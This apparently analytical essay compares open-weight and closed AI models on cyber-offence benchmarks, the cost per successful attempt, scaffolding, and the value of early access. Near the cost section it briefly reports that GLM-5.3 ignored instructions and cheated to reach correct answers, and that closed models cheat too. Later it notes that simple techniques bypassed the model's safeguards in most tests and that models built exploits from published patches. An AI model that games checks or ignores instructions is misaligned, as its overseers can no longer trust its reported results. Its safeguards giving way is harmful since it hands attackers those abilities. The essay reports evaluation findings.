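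In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the Cyber-ECI, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. Mythos Preview scored 165, and the best closed models in October scored 171. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

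The two estimates differ mainly because they measure the lag up to different dates. AISI counts from one model's release to the other's, while Epoch AI counts back from October, about two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Counted from release to release, GLM-5.3 was roughly four to five months behind, which is within AISI's range. The two organisations also ran different tests on different models.

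*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect on an index of general ability. When Moonshot AI published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

The big gains of spring 2026 don't seem to have lengthened the lag in security. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, concludes that the gap "has broadly held". The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download about seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and almost five months after it released Mythos 5. In May, Cheng and colleagues had predicted that models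 at the level of Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, and for attacks on simulated networks it took a little under six.

The practical lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models to, as on public ones. It adds that companies hosting open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests. Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its staff's work, and Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

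The length of the lag also depends on the starting date. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz accepts a lag of 4 to 7 months only for publicly released models, excluding the restricted Mythos models. Anthropic's staff used an early Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so the company's own lead was longer than its customers'.

### Cost per success

A cheap attempt that usually fails can cost more than an expensive one that usually works. The simplest fair comparison is the cost per success, which is the price of an attempt divided by the success rate, plus the cost of checking the failures:

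cost per success = c / p + k × (1 − p) / p

Here c is the price of one attempt, p is the success rate and k is the cost of finding out that an attempt has failed. The fraction (1 − p) / p is the average number of failures per success, which is three at a success rate of 25%.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 with a small model and $5 with a large one, and the large model succeeds 60% of the time. The table compares the models in two cases, one where an automatic test checks the work for free and one where a person spends $10 worth of time on each failure.

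| Small model's success rate | Small, free checking | Large, free checking | Small, $10 per failure | Large, $10 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.00 | $8.33 | $100.00 | $15.00 |
| 30% | $3.33 | $8.33 | $26.67 | $15.00 |
| 50% | $2.00 | $8.33 | $12.00 | $15.00 |

When checking is free, the large model is cheaper only if it succeeds more than five times as often as the small one. When people have to do the checking, a much smaller advantage can be enough. In the middle row, the large model is cheaper once checking a failure costs more than $3. In the last row, where the two models perform almost equally well, checking a failure has to cost more than $19 before the large model is cheaper.

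### What do real prices show?

Mythos Preview cost exactly five times as much per token as the Opus models, so Anthropic's models are a real case of this example. Epoch AI lists scores for three of them on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack simulations built by the security company Irregular. The next table combines these scores with the ExploitGym results, with one Opus attempt as the unit of cost. It assumes that the models used the same number of tokens per attempt and that checking was free.

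| Test and model | Relative price | Success rate | Relative cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, Opus 4.8 | 1 | 16.6% | 6.0 |
| CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview | 5 | 29.2% | 17.1 |
| CyScenarioBench, Mythos 5 | 2 | 36.7% | 5.4 |
| ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 | 1 | 1.7% | 60 |
| ExploitGym, Mythos Preview | 5 | 17.5% | 29 |

On CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview cost nearly three times as much per success as Opus 4.8. The price cut that came with Mythos 5 made the larger model slightly cheaper. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was cheaper per success than Opus 4.6 even at its launch price, because Opus 4.6 failed so often. It would have stayed cheaper even if it had used twice as many tokens per attempt as Opus 4.6.

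When both models can do a task every time, the cost per success is the price of an attempt, so the cheaper model is clearly the better value. In AISI's comparison of such tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. But these figures leave out every task that the cheaper model sometimes failed. A full run on a simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Opus model, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model seven months older.

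A model with a low price per token can also use many tokens, which raises its cost per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GLM-5.2 wrote about 43,000 output tokens per task on its general index, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1. GLM-5.2 was still the cheapest model at its level of ability, at about $0.46 per task.

Reported costs sometimes leave out failed attempts. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December tests cost about $42. *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* (Data Governance Signal) reports that Kimi succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one of the networks, and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. If Kimi's failed attempts on that network also cost $42 each, the cost per success was $140. To match that, Mythos 5 would have had to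 cost $28 or less per attempt, but AISI gave no cost for it. Ten attempts per model are also too few to tell whether the success rates differ.

The formula also works only if someone can recognise a success. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also covers. An automatic test may accept a right answer that a model reached by cheating, so a careful user also has to pay to check some apparent successes. Closed models cheat too, at rates that vary widely between developers, which is a reason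 to measure the checking cost for each model rather than assume it is low for expensive ones.

### A smaller model with a better scaffold

Instead of buying a larger model, someone can give a smaller one more attempts, a larger token budget and better tools. In the example above, one attempt with the large model costs as much as five with the small one. If attempts are independent, a small model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five, compared with the large model's 60%. A small model that succeeds 10% of the time has only a 41% chance. The two options have the same chance of success when the small model succeeds about 17% of the time.

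However, attempts are often far from independent, as METR's repeated runs showed. If a 30% success rate means the small model can always do 30% of the tasks and never the rest, five attempts still solve only 30%. Before relying on this approach, it is therefore worth running the small model several times on a sample of tasks to see whether repeated attempts succeed where the first failed.

Larger token budgets can improve a model's performance a lot. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured time horizons on 291 security tasks. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus estimated that horizons double every 5.7 months, so a gain that large would normally take about ten months. That is longer than the lag of open-weight models, which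 Lyptus also estimated at 5.7 months.

A weaker model with a large budget can therefore match a stronger one with a small budget. But the stronger model usually gains from a larger budget too, and a weaker one may stop making progress. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or the ability to keep to a long plan.

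The approach works best when the work divides into many separate pieces, a program can check each result cheaply, and a failed attempt does no harm. Searching for vulnerabilities fits fairly well, because many copies of a model can search different files at once. AISLE's results with small models came from this kind of task. So does fixing a bug that has a good set of automatic tests. The approach is much less suitable for a long task in which each step depends on the last, or for research that an expert has to judge. It also fails when there is only one chance. Cheng and colleagues note that someone using an exploit may get just one attempt, so a model that produces a dependable exploit has an advantage that extra attempts can't replace.

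Users can also try the small model first and send only its failures to the large one. If the small model succeeds on 30% of tasks and checking is free, the average cost per task falls 10%, from $5.00 to $4.50. The overall success rate stays at 60% if the large model can do everything the small one can. The saving is a modest return for running two models, and it disappears if the small model's success rate falls to 20% or lower.

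All these methods move complexity from the model into the system around it. Someone has to divide the work, run the tests, remove duplicates, record what each attempt did and adjust everything when the model changes. Five attempts also produce five transcripts to monitor. Even Mozilla's elaborate bug-finding system gained from a stronger model. The provider of a large hosted model does most of the difficult engineering once and spreads the cost over all its customers, while each user of a small model with an elaborate scaffold has to do much of it again.

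Choosing an open-weight model doesn't avoid the hardware problem either. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even GLM-5, with 744 billion, needs roughly 1,490 GB of memory (freeCodeCamp, *GPT-5.4 vs GLM-5*). Most users will rent such models from a hosting company, so choosing one will save them money but won't reduce complexity.

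### Who gains from being early?

Defenders have the strongest case for paying, because they need to find and fix vulnerabilities before an open-weight model catches up and gives attackers the same abilities without the developer's controls. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Project Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached malicious users. In the article's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The article comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models.

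Finding a flaw early protects people only once they have installed the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six recent Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,000 per release. A few months' lead is therefore worth much less to an organisation that takes months to update its software, and faster updates might protect it more than a better model would.

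The teams fixing security flaws were also under strain by autumn. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". He sees the pressure on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, because it shows that people and money are going into repairs.

Defenders can use cheaper models too. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, cites tests by two security companies in which GLM-5.2 compared well with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. A sensible defender might use a cheap model for routine searches and save the strongest one for confirming which flaws are serious, the task where Mythos Preview had its clearest advantage.

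For most other users, waiting costs little. Suppose a company spends $20,000 testing a new frontier model and adapting its systems to it, then gains $5,000 a month over its current model, net of the higher price. If a cheaper equivalent arrives after four months, the company has only broken even; after seven, it is $15,000 ahead. A company whose current model already does the job dependably gains almost nothing in either case.

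A user who moves to each new frontier model as it appears stays several months ahead of one who always waits for cheaper models to catch up, but also keeps bearing the extra cost. Research groups and software companies in close competition may find that worthwhile, while someone who mainly summarises documents probably won't.

People who wait for cheaper models depend partly on customers who pay for the largest ones. Mowshowitz says GLM-5.2, for example, was distilled from Claude. If fewer customers paid for the largest models, developers would have less reason to build them, and cheaper equivalents might take longer to arrive.
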